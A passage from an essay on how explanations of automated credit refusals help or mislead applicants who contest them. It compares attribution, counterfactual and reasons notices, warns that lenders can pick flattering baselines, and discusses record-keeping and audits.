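Each notice correctly describes what the formula did with the record and alerts the applicant to the supposed missed payment. But the notices could lead applicants to different conclusions about how much correcting the record would help. An applicant who reads the attribution may add 16.25 points back, get 46.25, and conclude that a correction wouldn't be enough, when it would actually raise the score to 70. The most detailed notice could therefore lead the applicant to drop a complaint that would succeed.

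The statement of reasons doesn't mislead in this way, but only the counterfactual shows that correcting the record would reverse the decision.

To *contest* a decision is to argue to someone who can change it that they should. Applicants can argue that a fact is wrong, that the lender misapplied its rule or that the rule is unfair. Of the three notices, the counterfactual is the most useful for disputing a fact. It also helps applicants argue that the lender misapplied its rule, because an ombudsman can rerun the formula without the missed payment and check the lender's claim. None of the notices helps much in arguing that the rule is unfair, since none gives the lender's reasons for treating the combination so harshly.

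A better letter would add the date and source of the missed payment, the evidence for the rule, and the name of someone with authority to change the decision. If the evidence is that 9 of 12 past borrowers with both problems defaulted, the applicant can object that 12 cases is a small sample. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) treats the right to contest as central to Article 22 of the GDPR and argues that people may be entitled to more evidence than XAI researchers have usually assumed.

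Counterfactuals are less dependable as advice about a future application than as grounds for challenging a past refusal. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is two years older by the time she has followed the advice, so it may no longer hold. Her change in age doesn't affect a challenge to the original refusal, because that challenge depends on what the lender should have done at the time.

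### Explanations that suit the lender

The lender writes the notice and has an interest in how the applicant reacts. It may prefer to emphasise the debt, which the applicant can't deny, over a missed payment that may be the lender's own clerical error. An attribution can help it do so, because the missed payment gets a score of 0 if the lender compares the applicant with somebody who has also missed one.

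Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the giver and the receiver have opposing interests. The methods leave many choices to the giver, and the receiver usually can't tell what the giver chose or why. Companies can also make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

The law partly limits this freedom. US lenders may not leave out a principal reason, and European companies must describe what they actually did. A regulator could go further and fix the method in advance, for example by requiring refusal letters to list every fact that, if changed alone, would have reversed the decision. The lender could then no longer pick a convenient baseline. Even so, CK's case shows that a company can send information that contradicts its own score, and the recipient may not be able to prove the contradiction from the letter.

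### What records and audits add

A record lets someone compare the explanation with what happened. For each refusal, the lender should keep the application data, the version of the formula, the pass mark, the score and the letter, and note whether an officer reviewed the case. The record would also show who entered the missed payment in the file and when, which nobody can learn by analysing the formula.

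Regulation B requires US lenders to keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months. The EU postponed the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, the right to an explanation therefore appears to have started 16 months before the Act's duty to keep the logs that could confirm an explanation.

An *audit* examines many decisions together and can find problems that don't show in any single case. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have both high debt and a missed payment on file. Two of its branches each receive 1,000 applications, and 30% of the applicants at each have high debt. The first branch records a payment as missed after three days and the second after thirty, so 40% of applicants at the first have a missed payment on file, compared with 10% at the second. If high debt and missed payments are unrelated, the first branch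 refuses 120 people and the second refuses 30. All 150 could receive a letter that states the reasons correctly without learning that the branches count missed payments differently.

An auditor who compares the branches would notice the gap at once. Explanations could then show that missed payments account for it, and the records would lead the auditor to the two definitions. But the auditor needs access to all the decisions, because a lender that chooses which files to hand over can hide a pattern as easily as it can choose a flattering explanation.

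The audit wouldn't reverse anyone's refusal by itself. Bovens makes a similar point about public audit offices, which often can't enforce a remedy for the problems they uncover. A regulator or court would have to ask the lender why three days is a fair limit at one branch when the other allows thirty, and order it to reconsider the refusals if it has no good answer.
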